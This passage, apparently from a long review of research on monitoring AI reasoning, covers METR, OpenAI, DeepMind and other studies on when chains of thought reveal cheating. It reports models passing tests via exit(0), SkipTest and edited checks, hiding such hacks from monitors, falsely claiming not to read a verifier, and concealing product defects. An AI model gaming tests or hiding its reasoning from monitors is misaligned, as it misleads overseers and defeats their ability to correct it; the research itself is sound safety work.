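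It used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw these numbers in a dream, then calculates 23. The model gives a false source for the numbers but shows the calculation, so its reasoning passes only the relaxed test.

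Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B weren't reliably faithful in the strict sense, even on complex clues, but they were almost always faithful in the relaxed sense. METR found three plausibly unfaithful runs among the 21,272 with clues that required reasoning, and even those may have been mislabeled.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked o3 whether the model being tested had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of clue use and raised a false alarm on 3.8% of honest solutions. It also caught about 99% when the clue was so simple that the model never needed to reason about it. o3 could therefore reliably detect clue use from the reasoning, even when the reasoning was unfaithful.

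The task probably made detection easier. To hide the clue, a model would have had to invent a convincing solution to a problem it couldn't solve, whereas a model swayed by a professor only has to argue for one of four options. The honest solutions also came from problems that the models could sometimes solve, so o3 may have relied partly on signs that a model was stuck. Models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make them pay attention. That prompt could also have encouraged them to mention the clues. However, METR found that the results held up under modest attempts to make models hide their reasoning.

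Bürger and colleagues show that monitoring can fail even when reasoning is necessary. A model may need to reason to reach the answer without needing to reason about whatever the monitor is looking for. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, choose among 10 thyroid diagnoses using a patient's record, and kept only cases where it had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without reasoning. Then they removed one fact at a time and sampled the model's reasoning many times with and without it. If the model gives the right diagnosis with probability p₁ when it has the fact and p₀ when it doesn't, the share of right diagnoses that the fact influenced is at least

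(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the probabilities are 50% and 40%, for example, the fact influenced at least 20% of the right diagnoses. Where facts had a noticeable effect, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right diagnoses on average, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either as a reason for the diagnosis.

The fact seems to have influenced the answer mostly through the reasoning, although the reasoning did not show this influence. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had instead reasoned without the fact and adjusted its answer at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and inserted the fact where the model settled on a diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

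These findings are compatible with METR's. Solving a puzzle takes several dedicated steps, but a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without being the subject of any. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when what is being monitored requires enough consecutive steps of its own, provided training doesn't reward hiding it. Planning sabotage would probably meet that condition, but a prejudice against some job applicants might not. Their experiments covered only harmless influences in models of up to 31 billion parameters, so the prediction still needs testing on serious misbehaviour and in larger models.

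### Rewards for keeping to one language

Developers can also train models to write more readable reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarding it only for right answers and the required format. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

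For DeepSeek-R1, they started with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then added another term to the reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.9. A model can get the full reward with any text in the target language, including a derivation that omits a decisive hint. The reward makes reasoning more legible without making it more faithful. Unlike a penalty on admissions of cheating, it gives the model no reason to hide anything.

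In comparison runs, the language reward slightly reduced performance, which Guo and colleagues accepted for the sake of readability. The reward didn't cause the much larger drop in the AIME score, to 59.0%, at R1's first checkpoint. They attribute that drop to the small number of starting examples, and the score recovered to 74.0% after reinforcement learning that included the language reward.

Other work points to a similar trade-off. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that training on accuracy alone gave the best accuracy but a language-consistency score of zero, because responses in English earned more reward. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), reasoning models kept to the requested language less consistently as tasks became harder. However, in the *Logic-RL* (2025) experiments, mixed-language reasoning was associated with worse performance.

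Another of R1's rewards could have affected its honesty more directly. Guo and colleagues scored only the final summary for helpfulness, but they scored the reasoning as well for harmlessness. This could teach a model to leave harmful considerations out of its reasoning. They used the harmlessness reward only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, and its effect on disclosure is unclear, but it means R1's results on the hint tests don't reflect outcome rewards alone.

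### Illegible reasoning

Korbak and colleagues warned that scaling up training on outcomes could make reasoning drift away from readable English, and that length penalties could make models skip important steps. A 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, seemed to show such drift. GPT-4o graded DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 100 difficult science questions, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score was 4.3, and the paper reported that 29.4% of responses scored above 7. Some passages were strings of unrelated words.

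*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. R1's share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%. The original paper's author accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Most of R1's gibberish therefore seems to have come from the hosting rather than from its training.

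The rerun also suggests that the gibberish wasn't helping R1 much. On the original host, 42 of 60 highly illegible responses ended in a wrong answer. For the questions with the least legible reasoning, 78% of answers were wrong on the original host and 48% on the new one, so question difficulty can't explain all of the failures.

The paper's author replied that illegible text could be worse than clear reasoning but still better than none, and that other results in the paper suggested models got some use from it. The author sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, though clearer reasoning did better on some questions and worse on others. The rerun's author suspected that the gibberish was no better than stopping early, but hadn't tested this.

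OpenAI's models provide better examples of illegible reasoning. The rerun's author describes o3's reasoning on similar science questions as starting out strange but readable and soon becoming much harder to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that this behaviour was hard to reproduce in open models and that language models are limited as judges of it.

Strange wording can still carry information, as o3's use of "watchers" did, but only to readers who have learned the terms, and others need a translation. Davies and Bearman point out that in a recent report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" alongside the agents' original reasoning.

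## OpenAI's experiment with penalising incriminating reasoning

Developers can penalise a model for writing in its reasoning that it plans to cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), which OpenAI summarised in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). According to a Stanford AI Lab history of chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, the term "CoT monitoring" first appeared in this research, although Naihin and colleagues had monitored the written thoughts of AutoGPT, an early agent, in 2023. Companies began using CoT monitoring in production about a year after OpenAI's paper.

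### Monitoring a frontier training run

Before penalising any of the model's reasoning, the researchers checked whether reading it was useful. They were training a frontier model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on coding tasks. For each task, they gave the model a partly written code repository and told it to make all the unit tests pass. (A unit test is a short program that checks one piece of code.) The model alternated between reasoning and actions, such as viewing or editing files. GPT-4o, given a simple prompt, acted as the monitor.

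The model found many ways to pass the tests without doing the work. The blogger thezvi reproduces several in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. In one case, the model decompiled files containing the solution, which someone had accidentally left in the repository. In another, it wrote code to find the test file and look up the expected answer. Two hacks spread to nearly all the training environments. One used exit(0), which ends a Python program and reports success, and the other raised SkipTest, which tells the testing software to skip a test.

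The researchers could use these two hacks to check the monitor. Each requires a particular string in the code, so a text search can find it regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning, and both hacks were common enough to provide plenty of cases. The searches aren't perfect, since a legitimate program can have a good reason to exit early or skip a test. They also miss other hacks, so a correct flag on one of those counts as a mistake. The searches may therefore understate the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that were right.

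The table compares a monitor that saw the reasoning and the actions with one that saw only the actions. The last two columns follow from the recall and precision.

| Monitor saw | Recall | Precision | Missed per 1,000 hacks | False alarms per 1,000 hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 95% | 77% | 50 | 284 |
| Actions only | 60% | 81% | 400 | 141 |

A monitor that read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions missed one-eighth as many hacks as a monitor that saw only the actions, but it raised twice as many false alarms. The actions-only monitor caught almost no hacks that the other missed. OpenAI expects the gap between them to widen as agents' work becomes more complex, because a planted bug is hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code but easy to suspect if the agent has written "Let's hack".

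The team had noticed both hacks and later patched them by hand. Recall could be lower for hacks that nobody noticed, and no string search can measure that. For these two, though, the model's reasoning was a very good guide to what it did, at a time when no reward applied to that reasoning.

### Training against the monitor

Baker and colleagues next tested whether penalising these admissions would stop the cheating. They trained a less advanced agent on coding tasks in which it could edit the tests. They counted an attempt as cheating if all the tests passed but some failed once the researchers undid the agent's edits to them.

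In one of OpenAI's examples, a test required a certain value to be zero. The agent replaced that check with a statement that does nothing, so the test passed. The attempt would count as cheating because the test would fail with the check restored. This rule misses a program that only returns the answers the tests expect, because it still passes the original tests. The rule could also count an honest correction to a faulty test as cheating. But it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, and it applies equally to every agent in the experiment.

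The baseline agent earned its reward by passing the tests. A second agent did too, but it earned less if its reasoning triggered a monitor. The researchers showed this monitor only the reasoning, not the agent's actions, so that they could study pressure on the reasoning in isolation. OpenAI notes that the agent could get away with such blatant edits only because the monitor couldn't see them.

The penalised agent cheated less than the baseline agent and solved more tasks honestly. However, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. The baseline agent kept stating its plans to cheat. In one attempt, it wrote that it could define a function to skip every test, and then added that function to the code. Baker and colleagues call the penalised agent's behaviour obfuscated reward hacking, because the agent kept hacking but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

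The baseline agent's openness is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in recall, since both agents trained on the same kind of task. It also allows a comparison of the cheating that escapes notice, which is

undetected cheating = cheating rate × (1 − recall)

If the monitor caught 90% of the baseline agent's cheats, the penalised agent would have more cheats go undetected as long as it cheated more than a tenth as often. A developer who can correct or discard flagged work might therefore be better off with the baseline agent, even though it cheats more.

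### The early benefit

For about the first quarter of training, the agent became more capable without hacking more than the baseline agent. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the researchers call the penalty "a strict improvement" over this period. After that, the agent began to fool the monitor. In the smaller Python experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the change came at around step 400 of 1,500, also about a quarter of the way through. The similar timing is probably a coincidence, since researchers choose how long a run lasts.

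A simplified picture of reinforcement learning shows why the benefit can come first. Suppose an agent can attempt a task honestly, cheat openly or cheat silently. Honest attempts earn 0.2 on average and silent cheating earns 1. Open cheating also earns 1, unless a penalty reduces that to 0. At the start, the agent cheats openly as often as it works honestly, and cheats silently a thousandth as often. Training multiplies the frequency of each strategy by

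e^(k × average reward)

where k is the amount of training so far, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 100%. If the monitor flags every open cheat and nothing else, the results are as follows.

| Training so far (k) | Cheating, no penalty | Cheating, with penalty | Flagged attempts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 92% | 36% | 35% |
| 6 | 99% | 30% | 21% |
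| 9 | 99.9% | 60% | 7% |

Cheating falls at first because nearly all of it is open, and open cheating is no longer rewarded. Silent cheating is rare at first but still earns the full reward, so it grows until it overtakes honest work. The number of flags falls throughout, even while cheating doubles. These numbers are invented, but the order of events matches OpenAI's experiment. Judging by them, the length of the initial decline in cheating seems to depend on how rare silent cheating is at the start, so a developer can't assume that the decline will last as long in another model.

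As thezvi points out, the share of tasks that OpenAI's real agents solved honestly eventually declined with or without the penalty, because cheating remained the easiest way to get the reward.

### Discarding flagged attempts

Developers can also leave the monitor out of training and use it afterwards to screen an agent's work. Baker and colleagues tested this with rejection sampling, in which the agent makes up to 32 attempts and those the monitor flags are discarded. They compared this with training against the monitor and described the results as mixed. thezvi's summary is that rejection didn't help much.

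Screening can't remove cheats that the monitor no longer flags, and it has limits even when an agent admits nearly all its cheating. Suppose that on a hard task the agent cheats in 99 attempts out of 100 and solves the task honestly in the other one. The chance of getting at least one honest solution in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. If the monitor misses 5% of cheats, an attempt is also about five times as likely to be an undetected cheat as an honest solution, so most of the work that passes screening will be cheating. Screening works much better when the agent often succeeds honestly, which is one reason to prefer a reward that makes cheating less common.

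### Cheating that needs little reasoning

The penalised agent may have had little to hide. In OpenAI's example, the agent examines a bug at some length and mentions changing the test only in passing. *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a LessWrong forum discussion, shows how hard such text is to interpret. One commenter at first suspected that the agent was reasoning in a private code, partly because it used the odd word "depurate" and wrote more than the baseline agent. After rereading the example, the commenter largely withdrew the suspicion and decided that the first part of the reasoning was apparently a genuine attempt to find the bug.

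Another reader had pointed out to the commenter that deleting a check is so simple that a model can do it without reasoning. If so, the baseline agent's announcements were optional, and the penalty removed them without changing how the agent worked. A comment on a LessWrong page about Anthropic's hint experiments, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, makes the same point about simple reward hacks in general. Its author is more hopeful about plans that a model would have to work out in writing.

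The tests of necessary reasoning by METR and Google DeepMind support that hope to some extent. OpenAI's experiment doesn't contradict them. It shows that training can remove an admission the agent didn't need, but it doesn't show whether training could also remove a plan the agent needed.

Anwar and colleagues tested how much their smaller Python model depended on its written reasoning. The model had often described a general solution and then written code that worked only for the visible tests. After they retrained it to write more informative reasoning, the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. When they combined the reasoning of one version with the code-writing of the other, most of the gain came from the reasoning. The original model could already write correct code when given the retrained model's reasoning. So, at least in this setting, written reasoning still affected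 the code of a model that had learned to mislead its monitor.

There is also little evidence that a model in OpenAI's work set out to deceive its trainers. During the frontier run, which had no penalty on reasoning, a separate monitor looked for remarks about the model's own training. It flagged only a few hundred samples, and most were false alarms triggered by phrases such as "As ChatGPT". One LessWrong commenter observed that the published examples show the model trying to pass tests but never mentioning that it wants a reward. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, similarly thought the agent had simply found a better way to reach its goal. He added that a model with more awareness of its situation might realise it should hack covertly.

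The experiment tested one fairly simple form of cheating on one kind of task, with an agent that was already behind the frontier in 2025. It also used the same monitor throughout training. Hobbhahn limited his conclusion to fixed monitors, while thezvi expects much the same result from a monitor that developers keep updating, but neither had an experiment to settle the question. Later evidence suggests that the direction of the effect generalises better than its size. In Google's small Gemini run, pressure on the reasoning also made the model disclose fewer of its hacks, but it still mentioned most of them. Google DeepMind has also found penalties that don't lead models to hide anything.

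### The case for leaving reasoning ungraded

OpenAI recommends that developers of frontier models not apply strong optimization pressure directly to the chain of thought. It acknowledges that light pressure can produce a more capable and better-behaved agent, but advises extreme caution even then, because it would be hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

To keep the early benefit, developers would have to stop at the right moment. In this experiment, the researchers knew when the benefit ended only because they could restore the original tests, and most real tasks have no such check. A developer who had a reliable check that was easy to run could put it straight into the reward and wouldn't need to grade the reasoning at all. If the check is too demanding to run on every attempt but practical on a sample, light pressure is easier to defend, provided the sample is large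 enough to catch cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal while such cheating is still rare.

Leaving reasoning alone means giving up some performance, a loss that Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. In their experiment, the penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalised one. OpenAI considers this gain too small to justify losing a good monitor. Leaving reasoning alone also has commercial drawbacks. Unfiltered reasoning may contain material that a company's policies don't allow it to show to users, and OpenAI's solution is to have a separate model summarise or clean up the text. Reasoning also costs money to generate, which gives companies a reason to shorten it.

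However, readable reasoning can be useful to customers. A LessWrong commenter said they had struggled with a task on o3-mini, whose reasoning was hidden, then quickly found the problem by reading Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. The model hadn't been leaving enough room to work through one step. The commenter switched to Claude for that task and argued that legible reasoning might gain developers more business than it loses them.

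OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured a different version of the monitorability tax. The researchers trained models of different sizes and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. The exact amount of extra computing power is uncertain because they trained each model only once and one didn't fit the trend. They also found that monitorability barely changed over two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, apart from a rise near the start. Although there were only two runs, the result suggests that large amounts of training on outcomes needn't ruin the reasoning as a source of evidence.

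Leaving reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it will stay informative. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in a comment that thezvi quotes, agreed with the recommendation but warned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could still choose to keep its deception out of its reasoning. In an experiment that Anwar and colleagues reproduced from Haskins and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B was trained on synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers. Training on further documents taught it that a monitor read its reasoning and that it might be shut down if the monitor found signs of concealment. No reward was applied to the reasoning, and the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning. The model then denied defects in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. The original model almost never denied a defect, so there is no useful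 baseline for that detection rate. Pachocki's team at OpenAI now expects models in general to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

OpenAI also hoped that later research would find a safe way to optimize reasoning directly. Anwar and colleagues' first paper offers a candidate. For each prompt, the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The extra reward is

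log P(output given its own reasoning) − log (average of P(output) over all 16 pieces of reasoning)

adjusted for the length of the output. It's high when a piece of reasoning makes its own output much more likely than the other pieces do. If the model writes a general solution in its reasoning but then produces code that fits only the visible tests, the reasoning does little to predict the code and earns little. The reward doesn't mention cheating, so it gives the model no list of things to avoid saying.

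In the Python tasks, this reward kept the monitor accurate, and the model unlearned its cheating even though it was under pressure to satisfy the monitor. On maths problems, cheating never became established. With formal theorem statements, it became less common but didn't disappear. The researchers also had another model score the reasoning for coverage, as Emmons and colleagues had done. For Python, the average score out of 4 was 0.81 with the task reward alone, 1.67 after adding the monitor's reward and 2.60 after also adding the new reward. The monitor's reward roughly doubled the coverage score while making the monitor less accurate, so reasoning can score higher for coverage and still be more misleading.

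A model might learn to game this reward too, for instance by copying its answer into its reasoning. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of them, and the researchers concluded that current models don't seem to exploit the reward much. Still, just telling the model about the grader was enough to change its reasoning text a lot.

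### Pressure through repairs and feedback

Even developers who follow OpenAI's advice can put some pressure on reasoning. When the team found exit(0) and SkipTest, it fixed the environments that allowed them. Suppose an environment has 20 loopholes, and the model mentions 19 of them in its reasoning when it uses them. If developers fix every loophole that the monitor reveals, only the one the model uses without mentioning it will remain, and the next training run will reward the model for using it. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. Korbak and colleagues note that the effect could build up over several training runs.

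Users can have a similar influence if they see the reasoning before they rate an answer, because how the reasoning reads then affects their ratings. Developers can prevent this by hiding the reasoning from whoever gives the score. However, a model may still carry habits over from its answers into its reasoning, and later work has found that the resulting concealment can spread to tasks outside the training.

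## Rewards on the answer that also change the reasoning

Rewards on a model's final output can also change its reasoning, an effect researchers call spillover. OpenAI's advice to leave reasoning ungraded may therefore not be enough. The text proxy here is still an admission of cheating in the reasoning, but the training pressure on it is indirect.

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2025 paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Drori, Marks and colleagues trained models against monitors that saw only the output. The models still learned to write reasoning that hid bad behaviour. The researchers propose two mechanisms for this and a way to interrupt each.

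### How the pressure reaches the reasoning

A language model normally uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to write its reasoning and its answer. Training it to avoid a subject in its answers may therefore make it avoid the subject in its reasoning too, an effect called parametric spillover. Korbak and colleagues warned about this earlier in 2025, giving the example of training answers to look good to a preference model.

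Conditional spillover could happen even if the reasoning and the answer came from separate networks. A model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, so an answer is more likely to mention cheating if the reasoning does. Suppose a model always cheats and gets 1 point for passing the task, minus 0.5 if its answer mentions the cheating. Suppose also that the answer mentions the cheating 80% of the time when the reasoning does, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The average reward is then 0.6 when the reasoning mentions the cheating and 0.9 when it doesn't, so training makes the model less likely to mention cheating in its reasoning.

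Both mechanisms can be seen in the update rule of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. Each attempt changes the weights in proportion to

(task reward + text reward) × (push towards this reasoning + push towards this output)

where a "push" is the change in the weights that would make that text more likely. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term in which the text reward multiplies the push towards the reasoning. That term produces conditional spillover. Parametric spillover comes from the push towards the output, because it changes weights that the model also uses to reason.

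### Word penalties and a judge

*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (2025), an earlier research note from the same project, describes tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one puzzle, the model learned which objects set off a detector and had to predict whether a new object would. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the short explanation that came with the answer, and in some runs the word also disappeared from the reasoning. In those runs the penalty spilled over into the reasoning, but the reasoning did not necessarily lose any information, since the model could reason about the same objects in other words.

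In another task, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones, then submit its answer to a small checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the answer stored in the program, so the correct answer would fail. Apart from lucky guesses, the model could pass only by reading the stored answer or altering the program, so a pass meant it had cheated, whatever it wrote.

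When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost disappeared from the reasoning, and the model passed as often as before. But the model typically called the ground truth "the answer" instead. In one example, it wrote that the verifier was expecting the answer 22. A monitor that understood the sentence would catch this, even though a search for the phrase would miss it.

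Penalizing the explanation's meaning did more damage. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the explanation that came with each command talked about reading the checking program. It did not see the command or the reasoning. Early in training, the model's reasoning openly mentioned that the program gave the answer as 7. Later, the reasoning only worked through the grid again. In most attempts, the model also claimed in its output that it couldn't read the program, while reading it in the same turn. The researchers saw no such claims in runs without the penalty.

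The pass rate was 93.8% without the judge's penalty and 82.6% with it. The penalty may have reduced cheating a little, but most attempts still involved cheating. In a run four times as long, the pass rate was 87% and the judge's penalty score for the reasoning fell to 0.05, so hardly any of the reasoning still discussed the program.

The researchers got these results with the first word penalties they tried, although they needed several versions of the judge's instructions. The effect in a larger model is harder to predict. A reader of the note suggested that a 4-billion-parameter model may barely distinguish its reasoning from its answer, and that spillover should be weaker in models that do. Pachocki's team has found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase CoT controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning.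 More control could help a model keep a habit out of its reasoning, but could also help it leave out incriminating material.

### Separate networks and separate rewards

To prevent parametric spillover, developers can use one network, the "mind", to write the reasoning and another, the "face", to write the answer. A penalty on the answer then trains the face to leave out the penalized content without changing the mind's weights.

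In the detector puzzle, training one network to write the reasoning (the "mind") and another to write the answer (the "face") sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. The researchers took the partial failure as some evidence of conditional spillover, because the mind still received more reward when its reasoning led the face to write an acceptable answer. Training with two networks took 30% longer in the island task. In general, it should need at most twice the computing power, and less if the face is a smaller model.

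To prevent conditional spillover, developers can stop the text reward from counting towards the reasoning. Mitrani and colleagues, who later tested whether spillover reaches new tasks, call this reward targeting. The update becomes

task reward × push towards this reasoning + (task reward + text reward) × push towards this output

In the invented example above, open and silent reasoning would both earn 1 point, so training would no longer favour silence. The shared weights would remain a problem, so the researchers suggest combining this method with separate networks. Drori and colleagues report that their mitigations gave a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning that monitorability or task performance improved without the other getting worse.

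Reward targeting works only if developers can separate the reward for what an answer achieves from the reward for how it sounds. This is simple when they have added a specific penalty for mentioning something. But a reward model trained on human preferences gives the whole answer one score, which mixes the two. In that case, separate networks would still protect the reasoning from parametric spillover, but developers would have no separate text reward to leave out.

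### Transfer to new tasks

In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, Mitrani and colleagues (2026) tested whether concealment spreads beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. If it were limited to those tasks, developers could look for it there. The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions in which the prompt leaked information that the model was supposed to ignore.

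| Dataset | Leaked information | Answer that earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing score | Incorrect scores from a grader | The one the scores favoured |
| Factual sycophancy | The user's belief | The one that agreed with the user |
| Code selection | A narrow set of test cases | A faulty program that passed them |
| World-affecting reward | A benefit to the user | The morally corrupt option |

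The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three of these datasets at a time and tested them on the fourth. They added 800 ordinary questions from the MMLU knowledge test to stabilise the models. The reward favoured using the leaked information, while another language model penalised any text that revealed that use. In some runs the penalty applied to the reasoning, and in others only to the summary that the trained model wrote afterwards for the user.

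When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models exploited the leaks almost every time on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of the reasoning. The same thing happened on the dataset they hadn't seen. It also happened when only the summary was under pressure, even in an additional test where users expressed dangerous medical beliefs. In one response, the model claimed in its reasoning to be confused about basic first aid for burns, then agreed with the user that essential oils were the right treatment. In other responses, the reasoning digressed into the grammar of the prompt, or looked like a normal attempt at the question and never mentioned the leak.

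The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs, so they are better evidence that concealment can transfer than of how often it does. To check whether the models had merely learned to react to the tags that marked the leaked information, the researchers rewrote the held-out questions so that the leaks appeared in ordinary prose. For Qwen3-8B trained with a penalty on its reasoning, concealment still transferred to code selection and revealing score but not to factual sycophancy, and the result for world-affecting reward was unclear. The tags therefore seem to explain only part of the effect.

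The model could use the leak in all of these tasks without reasoning about it, so its admissions were optional, as they may have been in OpenAI's experiment. Every run also penalised disclosure somewhere, so the experiment can't show how much of the model's silence about leaks would have developed if it had only been rewarded for exploiting them.

### Silence without a penalty on disclosure

That alternative is plausible, because Yan and Hewitt found uninformative reasoning in models that were not penalised for disclosure in either the reasoning or the output. In their programming task, the flawed reward favoured code that passed some tests and failed others. When a model drafted its code in its reasoning, the monitor could check the draft and sometimes caught the problem. But in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", leaving the monitor nothing to check.

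To test whether a conflict between the prompt and the reward caused the drop in monitorability, they also ran the word-limit task without the limit in the prompt, but kept rewarding answers that exceeded it. Monitorability fell further for two models and rose for the third, GPT-OSS-120B. That model's reasoning listed many topics for the answer to cover, which suggested to the monitor that the answer would be long.

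Yan and Hewitt's repair uses the models' tendency to reason mostly about whatever was in the prompt. After a training run with the flawed reward, they showed another language model a sample of outputs with their scores and asked it to propose eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most improved an untrained model's score when added to its prompt. They then trained a new copy of the original model, adding the description to the prompt for half of its attempts. They left the description out of the prompt when updating the weights, so the model learned to supply it in its own reasoning.

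The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85% on average, while the rate of cheating fell only from 87% to 79%. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the effect was mostly revelation. One model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The method works without anyone knowing the reward's flaw in advance, but it also caused false alarms. In one task, the correct behaviour was to score two equally good responses equally, but the inferred description included an instruction to aim for a tie "regardless of response quality". The monitor then flagged models that had learned the correct behaviour.

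### Silent cheating under a KL penalty

A KL penalty, which keeps a model's text close to a reference model's, can also affect reasoning that nobody grades. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found this while studying reward hacking in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

One study trained open models on difficult programming problems with three loopholes in the tests. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but code that used them still earned the reward for passing. Two runs with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model differed only in the weight on the KL penalty, β, which was 0 in one run and 0.02 in the other. Both models cheated at similar rates, but the one trained with the penalty was much more likely to work on a genuine solution in its reasoning and then submit a cheat, even though the prompt said that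 its reasoning had to match its output. A pair of runs with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model showed the same pattern.

The researchers did not claim that the penalty was the cause, because they had only these two comparisons and hadn't repeated them with other random seeds. They later found the same difference across three seeds of the larger Olmo model. A Qwen model often cheated silently even without the penalty, and nearly always did with it. These results still come from only a handful of runs, all with the same three loopholes.

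The original report also contains a likely exception. In another set of runs, the larger Olmo model first trained on documents about the loopholes and then received the same prompt. It cheated without mentioning this in its reasoning, apparently with no KL penalty (β = 0). A KL penalty may therefore make silent cheating more likely without being necessary for it.

The mathematics of the penalty suggests an explanation. Training with a KL penalty maximises the average of

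reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

If training could find the best possible model for this objective, that model would give each response a probability proportional to

p₀(response) × e^(reward/β)

where p₀ is the response's probability under the reference model. Two responses with the same reward therefore keep the relative frequency that they had in the reference model.

Suppose the reference model's reasoning plans a cheat in one of every 10,000 attempts, and half of those plans end in a cheat. In nearly all the other attempts, its reasoning plans an honest solution, but one in 1,000 of those attempts ends in a cheat anyway. Silent cheats are then 20 times as common as open ones. Both kinds pass the tests and earn the same reward, so ideal training with a KL penalty would leave about 95% of cheats silent, even with a small β.

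Without the KL penalty, conditional spillover could have the opposite effect to the one Drori and colleagues describe. In the same example, a plan to cheat leads to a rewarded cheat half the time, while honest reasoning on a problem too hard for the model is almost never rewarded, so training would reinforce the plans. Once the model had learned to cheat regardless of what it wrote, the reward would no longer favor reasoning that reveals the plan to cheat.

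In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment, the reply itself was either true or false, so a KL penalty favoured honesty by keeping replies close to those of a fairly honest reference model. Truthful replies also earned a reward, so the penalty only had to outweigh the extra reward for an undetected lie. In the programming runs, the model could seldom earn the main reward honestly, and a weak penalty didn't stop it from cheating. The penalty could still keep the reasoning similar to the reference model's, so the model wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt, followed by code that cheated. A large enough β should suppress the cheating as well. In a wider set of runs with the larger Olmo model, lower values of β led to cheating more consistently.

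The institute's researchers also tried applying the KL penalty only to the code, which roughly halved the rate of silent cheating. Passing the tests was worth 4 points, and deducting 0.5 when a judge found that the reasoning didn't match the output was enough to make it match. But that deduction is itself a reward on the reasoning text. Dropping the KL penalty from the reasoning also has a drawback, because the penalty helps keep the text readable.

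Models that cheated openly also showed more misaligned behaviour in unrelated tests. The researchers suggest that silent cheating may reflect memorised tricks that have less effect on the rest of a model's behaviour. They also note that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal its goals.

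## Google DeepMind's test of which rewards hide reasoning

Rewards on reasoning text have had very different effects. When OpenAI penalized an agent for incriminating reasoning, the agent learned to cheat without saying so. DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which gave the model no reason to hide anything. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) try to predict such differences before training. They split the reward into a part that depends on the model's output and a part that depends on its reasoning text, then ask whether a model can earn both parts while reasoning openly.

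### Conflicting, orthogonal and aligned rewards

To earn the output reward, a model has to do some computation, such as adding up numbers or planning a cheat. A reward on the reasoning conflicts with the output reward if it scores text that states this computation in plain words lower than text that leaves it out. The two rewards are orthogonal if both kinds of text score the same, and aligned if the text that states the computation scores higher. A conflicting reward should reduce monitorability, an aligned one should improve it, and an orthogonal one should make little difference.

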